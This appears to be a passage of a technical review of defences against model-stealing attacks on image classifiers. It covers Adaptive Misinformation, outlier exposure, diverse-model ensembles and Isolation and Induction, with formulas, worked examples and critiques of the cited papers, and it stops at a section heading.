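# Misleading labels for out-of-distribution queries as a defence against model stealing

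## How is a classifier copied through its interface, and why might wrong answers stop it?

Model stealing, or model extraction, means building a working copy of a machine-learning model using only its answers. These models are mostly classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Companies sell access to classifiers over the internet. The customer sends a picture and the company's server returns a prediction. The model never leaves the server, but the customer keeps the predictions and, with enough of them, can train another classifier on the pictures and their predicted classes. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, put the price of commercial image classification at about 1 to 10 dollars per 1,000 queries. Labelling the same pictures by hand takes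 far more effort and, in fields like medicine, requires an expert.

Someone with a copy can offer a competing service, or search the copy for inputs that fool the original. One family of defences tries to make the copy useless without denying anyone access. The service answers correctly when an input resembles its training data, and gives wrong or inconsistent answers otherwise. Whether this works depends mostly on which inputs attackers send.

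### From answers to a copy

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, explain the attack with a classifier that recognises dog breeds. This is the target model, the one that the attacker wants to copy. The attacker has no large collection of dog photographs but has plenty of cats. They send a cat, and the target, which has only dog breeds to choose from, returns a probability for each breed: perhaps 60 per cent Pomeranian, 25 per cent chow chow, and a little for everything else. The attacker stores the picture with its answer, does this some tens of thousands of times, and trains a second network, the surrogate, to give the same answers to the same pictures. If $y_k$ is the target's probability for class $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ the surrogate's, training pushes down the cross-entropy

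$$-\sum_k y_k \log \hat{y}_k,$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities coincide. Then the attacker turns the surrogate loose on dogs. What counts is surrogate accuracy, the share of the target task's own test inputs (dogs, not cats) that the surrogate classifies correctly.

The usual explanation for why this copying works is knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network picks up a "teacher" network's skill by imitating its outputs. If the target gives a picture of a fluffy cat a high score for Pomeranian, that score carries some information about which features lead the target to that breed. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) examined the pairs of pictures and answers used to train their surrogates. They found that the pairs made no sense for classes missing from the attacker's pictures, yet the surrogates still did well on real examples of those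 classes.

Pretraining also helps. Both those surrogates and their targets had been pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack on a traffic-sign classifier with the same kind of pretraining, and the surrogate reached 94.8 per cent accuracy against the target's 98.1. When they attacked a small traffic-sign network that had been trained from scratch, the surrogate reached only 54.5 per cent against the target's 91.5.

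A classifier can return soft labels, which give a probability for every class, or hard labels, which give only the most likely class. Lee and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier using each kind. With soft labels on 300 images, their surrogate agreed with the target on 97 per cent of test inputs; with hard labels, agreement did not exceed 96 per cent even with 19,200 images. Withholding the probabilities therefore slows an attacker down but does not necessarily stop them. Orekondy and colleagues found that surrogates trained on hard labels from a 256-class target still reached 0.76 to 0.84 of the original accuracy.

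Atli and colleagues found more uneven results. Hard labels reduced the accuracy of their surrogate of a 200-species bird classifier from 54.8 to 18.0 per cent, but that of their traffic-sign surrogate only from 92.4 to 91.6 per cent. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a hard label hides more information when there are more classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy of their surrogate of a ten-class target fell from 71.1 to 53.6 per cent.

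The attacker's other constraint is the query budget, the number of queries they can make before the money runs out or the provider becomes suspicious. Orekondy and colleagues allowed 60,000 queries in their main experiments. They also copied a commercial face-analysis service by spending about $30 on queries, and the copy reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance.

### Where the queries come from

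An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same kind of data as the target's training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For the dog-breed classifier, dogs are ID and cats are OOD. An attacker without a large set of ID inputs is data-limited and has to find substitutes, called proxy data. The attacker can use unlabelled proxy data because the target labels it.

The simplest proxy data are photographs from some other task. Orekondy and colleagues trained four targets and queried each with 60,000 pictures chosen at random from ImageNet:

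| Target's task | Share of its classes also in ImageNet | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The overlap column suggests that OOD is a matter of degree. Nearly half of the object classes occur in ImageNet, so some of those queries were probably close to ID. But the attacker had pictures of almost none of the bird species, and the bird surrogate still came within 8.5 points of its target's accuracy. Variety in the queries seems to matter a good deal. When Atli and colleagues queried their other targets with only retina scans, surrogate accuracy was between 3.9 and 41.9 per cent.

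Orekondy and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that learns during the attack what kinds of picture to send. It favours pictures that the target labels confidently, a variety of predicted classes, and pictures for which the surrogate's output still differs from the target's. Against the bird classifier, it increasingly chose pictures of birds and other animals, moving towards the target's own domain, and surrogate accuracy with ImageNet pictures rose from 68.0 to 69.7 per cent. Knockoff Nets remains a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two extraction attacks.

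A different kind of attacker has a few real examples and multiplies them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started from 150 images of handwritten digits and saw only hard labels. They queried the target with the images, trained a surrogate on the answers, and then used the surrogate to work out in which direction to change each pixel so that the output for the assigned class would change most. From every image $x$ they made a new one,

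$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big),$$

where $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label, $J_F$ is the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the surrogate's outputs with respect to the pixels) and $\lambda$ is the step size, here 0.1. They sent the new images to the target, added them to the collection and trained again. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. Surrogate accuracy rose from 24.86 per cent before the first augmentation to 81.20 after the sixth. With 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, it reached 67.00.

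This method, Jacobian-based augmentation, is designed to move images away from real ones. Papernot and colleagues suspected that after a few rounds the synthetic inputs left the valid range and needed clipping. Lee and colleagues found that it tended to produce images that the target misclassified, so the surrogate learned mistakes even without a defence. Papernot and colleagues had originally wanted a rough approximation of the target's decision boundaries, from which to craft inputs that would fool it, rather than a highly accurate surrogate. They also tried random noise as queries, but the surrogates learned nothing useful. Lee and colleagues got the same result and noticed that most noise images were assigned to a single class.

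Data-free attacks use no real images. Instead, the attacker trains a generator, a network that produces images, alongside the surrogate. According to *D-ADD* (2025), some of these attacks search for images on which the target is confident, and others for images on which the target and surrogate disagree. Neither goal requires the images to depict anything recognisable, which is a reason to expect them to lie far from the training data. Data-free attacks also need a much larger query budget. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that two of them, MAZE and DFME, need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands.

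Finally, the attacker may have in-distribution (ID) proxy data. Lee and colleagues gave their attacker images held back from the target's own dataset, and the 2026 multiplicity study sets aside a fifth of each dataset for the attack. It is hard to find better queries than such data. When Orekondy and colleagues used the target's own training images as queries, surrogates reached 0.92 to 1.05 times the target's accuracy, and the copy of the object classifier was more accurate than the original (82.6 against 78.8 per cent).

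### What the defender wants

Kariyappa and Qureshi write the defender's problem as a constrained optimisation. Let $f$ be the target as its customers experience it, defence included, let $f'$ be the surrogate that an attacker trains on its answers, and let $P_{def}$ be the distribution of ID inputs. The defender wants to

$$\text{minimise}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{def}}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(f'(x))\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{def}}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(f(x))\big]\ge T.$$

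The defender tries to make the surrogate perform as badly as possible on the target's task while keeping accuracy for ordinary customers at or above a threshold $T$. The attacker trains $f'$ to maximise the quantity that the defender minimises.

Both averages include only dogs, so the constraint lets the defender give any answer to the attacker's cat queries. If the defender could recognise OOD inputs perfectly, it could mislabel them without harming ordinary customers.

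Real detectors miss some OOD queries and flag some ID queries by mistake. The detection rate is the share of OOD queries that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ID queries that it flags. If an attacker sends 50,000 OOD queries and the detection rate is 90 per cent, the attacker gets 45,000 misleading answers and 5,000 unaltered ones. If the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent and every flagged query gets a wrong answer, customers lose at most 5 percentage points of accuracy (somewhat less in practice, since the target would have got some of those inputs wrong anyway). A stricter detector flags more OOD queries but also more ID queries, and $T$ limits how strict the defender can make it.

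The defence assumes that an attacker with limited data must send OOD queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi claim that all existing attacks do this. As evidence, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and recorded the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of each answer, which is the probability the classifier gives its top class. A low MSP suggests an unfamiliar input. Ordinary test images mostly had a high MSP, while queries from Knockoff Nets and Jacobian-based augmentation clustered at lower values.

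That evidence covers one target and two attacks, neither of which used a generator. A detector can also miss images that are OOD. If a generator is successfully trained to produce images that get confident answers, those images will have a high MSP however strange they are. The adaptive version of Knockoff Nets also rewards confidence. Orekondy and colleagues found that their eye-disease classifier gave confident predictions for all images when they queried it with a mix of its own training scans and pictures of birds, rooms and everyday objects.

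Atli and colleagues dispute the premise that attackers lack in-distribution data, because search engines and data vendors can supply unlabelled pictures for almost any task. The strength of this objection probably depends on the task. Anyone can collect dog photographs, but Lee and colleagues name medical records and employees' faces as inputs that an attacker would struggle to get. The defence also relies on a less discussed assumption that honest customers send in-distribution inputs, yet a dog owner who uploads a blurred picture of a mongrel may look much like an attacker.

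Earlier defences altered every answer, so they did not need to tell the two apart. Deceptive perturbations, the method of Lee and colleagues, distort the probabilities but keep the top class. Prediction poisoning mixes in a second distribution that pushes the surrogate's training in a wrong direction, and it may change the top class. Kariyappa and Qureshi objected that the first method leaves the attacker a correct hard label to train on, and that the second spoils answers for ordinary customers too. Their own defence, Adaptive Misinformation, therefore alters only the answers to suspicious queries.

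## How does Adaptive Misinformation work?

Adaptive Misinformation uses two classifiers behind one interface. The first is the target model, $f$. The second, which Kariyappa and Qureshi call the misinformation function, $\hat{f}$, has the same list of classes but is trained to give wrong answers. For each query, the server returns the target model's answer unchanged if the model's confidence is high, and otherwise returns the misinformation function's answer in the same format.

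The server checks each query separately and keeps no record of earlier queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi preferred this to looking for patterns in each user's history, because histories are hard to keep at scale and several attackers can divide their queries among themselves.

### Scoring how familiar an input looks

A neural classifier first computes a score for each class, which can be any number, and then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. If the scores for $K$ classes are $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

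$$y_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The MSP is the largest of these, $y_{\max}$. The defence compares it with a threshold $\tau$ that the defender chooses:

$$\mathrm{Det}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{ID} & \text{if } y_{\max}>\tau\\ \text{OOD} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This test takes almost no extra computation, since the target works out the probabilities anyway. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a simple standard for later detectors to beat. In the paper's experiments with images, text and speech, inputs that the classifier got right tended to have a higher MSP than inputs it got wrong or inputs from another kind of data.

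The MSP is a misleading measure of confidence, though. Softmax uses exponentials, so a modest change in one score can change the probabilities a lot. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 84 per cent; if the 3 becomes a 5, it gets 98 per cent. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91 per cent. A defender who treated anything above 50 per cent as a real digit would have accepted nearly all of that noise. An MSP threshold works only to the extent that real digits score higher than the noise.

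The right threshold also differs between targets. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested two image classifiers on photographs of scenes. The average MSP was 72 per cent for the classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 56 per cent for the one trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. A defender therefore has to choose $\tau$ separately for each target, based on the target's scores for in-distribution data.

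### Teaching the target to be unsure

Ordinary training gives a classifier no practice with inputs that belong to none of its classes. Every training picture has a correct class, and the classifier earns a lower loss by being confident about it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added the missing practice. Their method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier on a second set of unrelated inputs, $D_{out}$, for which the desired answer is an equal probability for every class. The loss becomes

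$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x'),\mathcal{U})\big],$$

where $D_{in}$ is the ordinary training set, $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each class $1/K$. For one outlier the second term equals

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x').$$

With three classes, an answer of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 to an outlier gives a loss of 2.85, while an answer of one third for each class gives 1.10, the lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes answers to outliers to be flatter, which lowers their MSP. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this loss matters relative to ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, which they chose so that classification accuracy hardly changed. They mostly applied the method to classifiers that were already trained,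 and gave most of the image models ten more passes through the data.

The defender doesn't know which pictures an attacker will send, so training on chosen outliers has to help the model detect other kinds too. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it often did. Training a house-number classifier with natural images as outliers made it better at detecting emojis. For a CIFAR-10 detector that caught 95 per cent of unfamiliar pictures, outlier exposure cut the false alarm rate on familiar inputs from 34.9 to 9.5 per cent, averaged over several kinds of unfamiliar picture.

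The outliers had to be real and varied. When the researchers made them by adding noise to pictures, the network memorised the noise and became no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped either, which they attributed to a lack of variety. The number of outliers mattered less, as 50,000 pictures from a much larger collection worked nearly as well as the whole collection.

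Kariyappa and Qureshi trained all their target models this way. They used Japanese characters as outliers for the classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing, ImageNet for CIFAR-10, and indoor scenes for a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. Their simulated attacker always queried with a different dataset from the one used as outliers, but for CIFAR-10 the two datasets were similar. The attacker sent CIFAR-100 pictures, and ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of animal and object, so the target had probably been trained on pictures much like the attacker's. ImageNet also contains dogs and ships, which are CIFAR-10 classes, so some of the outliers were arguably not outliers.

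Outlier exposure provides some defence by itself. If the model gives nearly equal probabilities to every class for an out-of-distribution query, such as a cat picture, an attacker learns little from the answer, even if the server returns it unaltered.

### Training a model to be wrong

The misinformation function learns from the target's ordinary labelled data. If $\hat{f}(x,y)$ is the probability that it gives to the correct class $y$, its loss is

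$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\big[-\log\big(1-\hat{f}(x,y)\big)\big].$$

Kariyappa and Qureshi call this reverse cross-entropy. It falls as the model assigns less probability to the correct class, whereas ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log \hat{f}(x,y)$, rises. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a reverse cross-entropy of 2.30, one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0 has a loss of 0.

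Only the correct class appears in the loss formula. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the loss is zero whether the model puts all its probability on pug or divides it evenly between pug and chow chow. Nothing in the training favours a particular wrong answer or level of confidence in it.

The larger gap is that the misinformation function is trained on pictures of dogs but used on out-of-distribution queries, such as pictures of cats. A cat has no correct dog breed, so a "wrong" answer for a cat has to mean one that differs from the target's answer. The loss doesn't measure this difference, because it doesn't include the target's answers. The defence therefore relies on the training generalising from dogs to cats. If fluffy fur makes the target more likely to answer "Pomeranian", it should make the misinformation function less likely to do so, whether the picture shows a dog or a cat.

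That is plausible, and there is some evidence that the training helps, since an untrained network in the same role protected a digit classifier less well. But the loss does not enforce it, so it depends on how the two networks generalise. A defender who already has a set of outliers could presumably pursue the goal more directly by training $\hat{f}$ to disagree with $f$ on them.

The training has a drawback for honest customers. If the detector flags a dog picture by mistake, the picture goes to a model trained to give wrong answers on exactly this kind of input. Random guessing among ten breeds would be right one time in ten, and the misinformation function should be right less often than that. Its answers are therefore probably most reliably wrong on false alarms, where the defender least wants errors.

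### Blending the two answers

The server combines the two models' answers into the one that it sends, $y'$:

$$y'=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\hat{f}(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

Prediction poisoning uses a similar weighted average in which the defender tunes $\alpha$, but here $\alpha$ depends on the query. It is close to 0 when the MSP is well above the threshold, one half at the threshold, and close to 1 well below it. The constant $\nu$ controls how quickly $\alpha$ changes, and Kariyappa and Qureshi set it to 1,000 in all their experiments.

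Suppose a classifier distinguishes only three breeds, Pomeranian, chow chow and pug, and uses a threshold of 0.95. The following table gives invented answers to three queries, with the probabilities in that order. To keep the comparison simple, the misinformation function returns 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 each time.

| MSP | $\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)$ | $\alpha$ | Target's answer | Answer sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
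| 0.97 | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 |
| 0.949 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.949, 0.040, 0.011 | 0.26, 0.15, 0.59 |
| 0.90 | −50 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 |

For the query with an MSP of 0.97, the customer gets the target's answer to within about a billionth. At 0.90 they get the misinformation function's answer, and the hard label changes from Pomeranian to pug. At 0.949 they get a mixture of the two answers. Its Pomeranian probability is $0.27\times 0.949+0.73\times 0.01$, or about 0.26, nearly all of it from the target.

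Such mixtures should be rare, because with these settings $\alpha$ lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the MSP is between about 0.945 and 0.955. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe the mechanism as a gradual switch, but with $\nu$ at 1,000 the change is almost abrupt.

The sigmoid has to be that steep to keep answers accurate for ordinary customers. If $\nu$ were 10 and the threshold still 0.95, $\alpha$ would be 0.38 even when the target model was completely certain, so more than a third of every answer would be misinformation. The top class might often stay the same, but the probabilities would be badly wrong for everyone.

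### How much a false answer reveals

A distorted prediction can still contain information about the correct one. If a defence changes class probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the classes keep their order, and a surrogate can learn a good deal from that order. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that prediction poisoning has this weakness, and that it explains why surrogates did well even when the defence made the predictions useless to ordinary users.

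To check their own method they used the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{k}\big(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\big)^2}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no class in common. The milder distortion in the previous paragraph is 0.26 from the true answer. In the bottom row of the table, the answer sent is 0.80 from the target's answer.

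Kariyappa and Qureshi compared Adaptive Misinformation with prediction poisoning on one target, a small network for handwritten digits, under a Knockoff Nets attack. They adjusted both defences until the target's accuracy for ordinary users was 92 per cent, then measured the distance between the answers sent and the target's original answers. The distances were larger under Adaptive Misinformation. They conclude that its false answers are uncorrelated with the original answers and give no information about them.

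The evidence doesn't establish this, because a large Hellinger distance shows only that two answers differ, not that one can't be recovered from the other. Suppose a defence swaps a two-class classifier's probabilities, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The distance is 0.63, yet anyone who knows about the swap can recover the true answer exactly. With two classes, reverse cross-entropy pushes the misinformation function towards this swap on ID data, since avoiding the correct class leaves only one other. The problem is probably much smaller for the paper's four targets, which had ten or 17 classes, because ruling out one class leaves many possibilities. Trying to predict the target's answers from the false ones would test this directly.

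The choice of 92 per cent accuracy also matters. The undefended digit classifier had an accuracy of 99.4 per cent, so the comparison used a setting that lowered accuracy for ordinary users by more than seven points, compared with the loss of less than half a point claimed in the abstract. A more lenient threshold lets more of the attacker's queries through to the target, and for those queries the distance between the true answer and the answer sent is practically zero.

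### Choosing the threshold

The defender controls how strict the system is through $\tau$. Under the rule above, the detector flags a query when its MSP is no higher than $\tau$, so raising $\tau$ flags more queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi state the opposite, that lowering $\tau$ catches more OOD inputs, in both their 2019 preprint and the version published in 2020 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. This looks like a slip in the wording, since the equations for the detector and for $\alpha$ both imply that raising $\tau$ catches more.

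Suppose an attacker's cat has an MSP of 0.93 and a customer's slightly blurred dog has 0.96:

- With $\tau$ at 0.90, both get the target's answer.
- With $\tau$ at 0.95, the cat gets misinformation and the dog a true answer.
- With $\tau$ at 0.97, both get misinformation.

The strictest setting might catch other cats that scored 0.96, but it also gives the dog's owner a wrong breed. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021) therefore class Adaptive Misinformation as an accuracy-constrained defence in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, meaning that it gives up some accuracy for ordinary users in return for security.

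The defender can run labelled ID inputs through the system and raise $\tau$ until accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level, $T$. The first few increases are likely to reduce accuracy only slightly, because they affect the honest queries that the target most often gets wrong anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that inputs a classifier gets wrong tend to have a low MSP, averaging 80 per cent for their CIFAR-10 classifier.

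An outside test gives an idea of the price. *Isolation and Induction* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, ran Adaptive Misinformation on four targets with settings meant to keep ordinary accuracy similar across the defences:

| Target's task | Undefended accuracy | Accuracy with Adaptive Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.46% | 99.41% |
| Clothing | 93.89% | 93.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.71% | 94.30% |
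| CIFAR-100 | 76.63% | 75.00% |

On the three tasks that Kariyappa and Qureshi also used, the loss in accuracy stays within the half a point they reported. On CIFAR-100, which they did not test, it is 1.63 points. This is probably because a classifier with a hundred classes and an accuracy of 77 per cent is unsure about many more honest queries, so a threshold that catches queries from attackers also catches more queries from customers.

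Kariyappa and Qureshi say that their defence doesn't suit applications in which the customer relies on the confidence of the answers, a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. For example, a clinic might accept confident classifications of scans and send the rest to a doctor. Adaptive Misinformation replaces the target's low-confidence answers, which are the ones the doctor should see. The replacement comes from a model whose confidence is unreliable, so it may well have high confidence.

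In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) propose limiting how much a defender can change any answer. They add up the absolute changes in the probabilities and require the sum to stay below a fixed limit, because customers benefit from knowing that the answer they get is close to the true one. In the bottom row of the three-breed table, the sum is 1.78 out of a possible 2. Adaptive Misinformation sets no such limit. It leaves most answers to honest customers almost unchanged but changes a few completely, and customers can't tell for certain which kind they have received.

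### What it costs to run

Kariyappa and Qureshi say the defence needs only a single inference pass and less than twice the computation of an undefended model. The server runs the target model and the misinformation function on the input, finds the largest of the target's probabilities and takes a weighted average of the two outputs. Prediction poisoning needs far more computation. According to *Isolation and Induction*, it requires one backward pass through a network for every class, plus a search for the best distortion, so a classifier with a hundred classes needs a hundred backward passes to answer one query.

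The same paper gives a slightly higher figure for Adaptive Misinformation, about two forward passes in total, because the misinformation function has the same architecture as the target. In the paper's timings, on an 18-layer network and one graphics card, every rival defence took at least 1.98 times as long as the paper's own method, which needs no more computation than an undefended model. "About twice" is therefore a fairer description than "less than twice".

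A provider could probably avoid much of this extra computation by running the misinformation function only when the target's MSP is near or below the threshold, since $\alpha$ is practically zero for confident answers. Most honest queries would then need only one forward pass. But flagged queries would take longer to answer, and an attacker who timed the replies could tell from the delay which answers were false.

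The provider also has to collect outliers, train a second network and store its weights alongside the target's before the first query arrives. The target needs training with outlier exposure, or at least some further training, so the provider can't add the full defence to a finished classifier without changing the classifier.

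## What other defences make answers to out-of-distribution queries useless?

Adaptive Misinformation keeps a second model on the server and switches to it when a query looks unfamiliar. Several later defences instead train the target model itself to give inconsistent, empty or wrong answers to out-of-distribution (OOD) queries, while still answering in-distribution (ID) queries correctly.

### Models that agree on dogs and disagree on cats

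Kariyappa and colleagues point out that existing attacks rely on the target giving similar answers to similar inputs, which lets a surrogate infer answers for pictures that fall between those it has seen. If similar pictures got unrelated answers, the surrogate would have no smooth pattern to learn.

The Ensemble of Diverse Models defence replaces the target model with several classifiers (five in the experiments) that have the same classes. All of them learn from the same labelled in-distribution data, so each could serve customers alone. Training also pushes them to give different answers from one another on a set of unlabelled outliers.

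The training needs a measure of how alike two answers are. For two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$, the cosine similarity is

$$\mathrm{CS}(p,q)=\frac{\sum_k p_k q_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}},$$

which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have no class in common. The coherence of the ensemble on an outlier is the highest similarity between any two members' answers $\tilde y_a$ and $\tilde y_b$:

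$$\mathrm{coherence}=\max_{a\neq b}\,\mathrm{CS}(\tilde y_a,\tilde y_b).$$

A maximum isn't a smooth function, which makes it awkward to minimise by gradient descent, so Kariyappa and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they call the diversity loss:

$$\mathrm{DivLoss}=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\mathrm{CS}(\tilde y_a,\tilde y_b)\big).$$

The full training loss for $N$ members is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in},\;\tilde x\sim D_{out}}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f_i(x),y\big)+\lambda_D\,\mathrm{DivLoss}\Big],$$

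where $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy and $\lambda_D$ sets how much disagreement matters relative to accuracy.

With five members there are ten pairs, and the approximation is loose. If one pair gives identical answers and the other nine have nothing in common, the identical pair gets 23 per cent of the weight in the gradient and each of the others about 9 per cent. So the loss works on all the pairs at once, which probably helps, because an attacker's queries reach all the members. (The paper gives the lowest possible loss as 0. By its own formula the minimum for ten pairs is $\log 10$, or 2.30, but a constant makes no difference to training.)

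The diversity loss rewards nearly the opposite of what outlier exposure rewards. If two members both spread their probabilities evenly over the breeds when given a cat, their similarity is 1, the worst possible score. To share no classes, the members have to concentrate their probabilities on different breeds, so their answers to cats can look quite confident.

When a query arrives, the server computes a hash $H(x)$, a whole number derived from the picture, and returns the answer of member number $1+(H(x)\bmod N)$. The defence needs a perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking copies of a picture the same value. A cryptographic hash changes when a single pixel changes, so an attacker could send slightly altered copies and average the members' answers.

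Kariyappa and colleagues build theirs from a small classifier $f_H$ that they train on an unrelated task and keep secret. For the CIFAR-10 target it reads house numbers. With $M$ classes, each split into $m$ levels of confidence, the hash is

$$H(x)=m\cdot\arg\max f_H(x)+\left\lfloor \frac{M\max f_H(x)-1}{M-1}\,m\right\rfloor.$$

The hash uses $M=10$ and $m=2$. If the secret classifier labels a picture of a cat as a 7 with probability 0.40, the hash is 14; if the probability is 0.80, the hash is 15. In a test on CIFAR-10 pictures, this hash sent most randomly altered copies to the same member, more reliably than a standard perceptual hash did.

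Suppose there are only two members, A and B, and three breeds: Pomeranian, chow chow and pug. An attacker sends photographs of three similar ginger cats. The numbers are invented:

| Photograph | Hash | Member A's answer | Member B's answer | Similarity | Top class sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | 14 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.90 | 0.08 | Pomeranian (from A) |
| Second cat | 15 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.07, 0.88 | 0.11 | Pug (from B) |
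| Third cat | 6 | 0.91, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.90 | 0.07 | Pomeranian (from A) |

Each member labels the cats consistently, but the attacker receives the labels Pomeranian, pug and Pomeranian. A surrogate that can hardly tell the three cats apart does best by giving them all the average answer, which is 62 per cent Pomeranian, 7 per cent chow chow and 31 per cent pug. To do better, it would have to learn which cats go to which member, which depends on how a house-number classifier responds to cats and has nothing to do with dogs. When a customer sends a real pug, both members should answer "pug", so it doesn't matter which one the hash picks.

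The scheme works only if the secret classifier spreads the attacker's pictures over several hash values. If it classified nearly every cat picture as a 7 with high confidence, one member would answer nearly every query, and its answers would be as consistent as an undefended model's.

It also works only if the disagreement carries over from the outliers to the attacker's pictures. Kariyappa and colleagues found that coherence on the attacker's pictures was much lower than in an ensemble trained without the diversity loss. But this is a weak test for two of their five targets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the outliers came from Tiny Images, the collection from which both CIFAR datasets were selected, and the attacker's pictures were CIFAR pictures too. *MISLEADER* (2025) also defends with an ensemble, but one made up of distilled models.

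### One network that leaves a surrogate little to learn

*Isolation and Induction* keeps a single network, the target $f$, and trains it against a second network $g$ that stands in for the attacker's surrogate. It trains $f$ to give answers from which $g$ learns as little as possible. The provider discards $g$ after training.

The part of the loss called induction uses outliers. It measures the gap between the stand-in's answer and the target's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical:

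$$\mathcal{L}_{ig}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{out}}\Big[\sum_k g_k(x)\log\frac{g_k(x)}{f_k(x)}\Big].$$

An attacker trains a surrogate to close this gap. If the target already answers a cat as an untrained surrogate would, there is no gap to close and nothing to learn. The full induction term also penalises the size of the training step that the stand-in would take, where $\theta_g$ stands for its weights:

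$$\mathcal{L}_{ind}=\mathcal{L}_{ig}+\beta\,\big\lVert\nabla_{\theta_g}\mathcal{L}_{ig}\big\rVert.$$

The other part, isolation, uses ordinary training data. For each picture it compares two training steps: the step that the stand-in would take if it learned from the correct label $y$, and the step it would take from the target's answer $\tilde y$. If $G$ holds the derivatives of the stand-in's log-probabilities with respect to its weights, the loss is the cosine similarity of the two directions:

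$$\mathcal{L}_{iso}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\big[\mathrm{CS}(\tilde y^{\top}G,\;y^{\top}G)\big].$$

Lowering it turns the surrogate's training away from the useful direction. The total loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus both terms, each multiplied by a weight.

The isolation loss penalises confident, correct answers on the kind of picture that customers send, while cross-entropy rewards them. If the target puts all its probability on the correct breed, the two steps are identical and the isolation loss is at its maximum. The training handles this conflict with gradient surgery, which removes the opposing part of one gradient when the two losses pull in opposing directions. The target lost at most 1.13 points of accuracy across four tasks, but the isolation loss may also have made its probabilities less reliable, which accuracy doesn't measure.

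Together, the two parts lower surrogate accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. On CIFAR-10, isolation alone lowered it by 4.3 points, induction alone by 1.2 points, and the two combined by 10.0 points.

The stand-in keeps its random starting weights throughout. When the researchers instead trained it in alternation with the target, one run gave little protection and another cut the target's own accuracy to 65 per cent. An untrained network usually gives fairly even probabilities whatever the input, so induction probably trains the target in much the same way as outlier exposure.

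To answer a query, the server just runs the trained network once and returns the result, whether the picture shows a dog or a cat.

### Answering from an early layer

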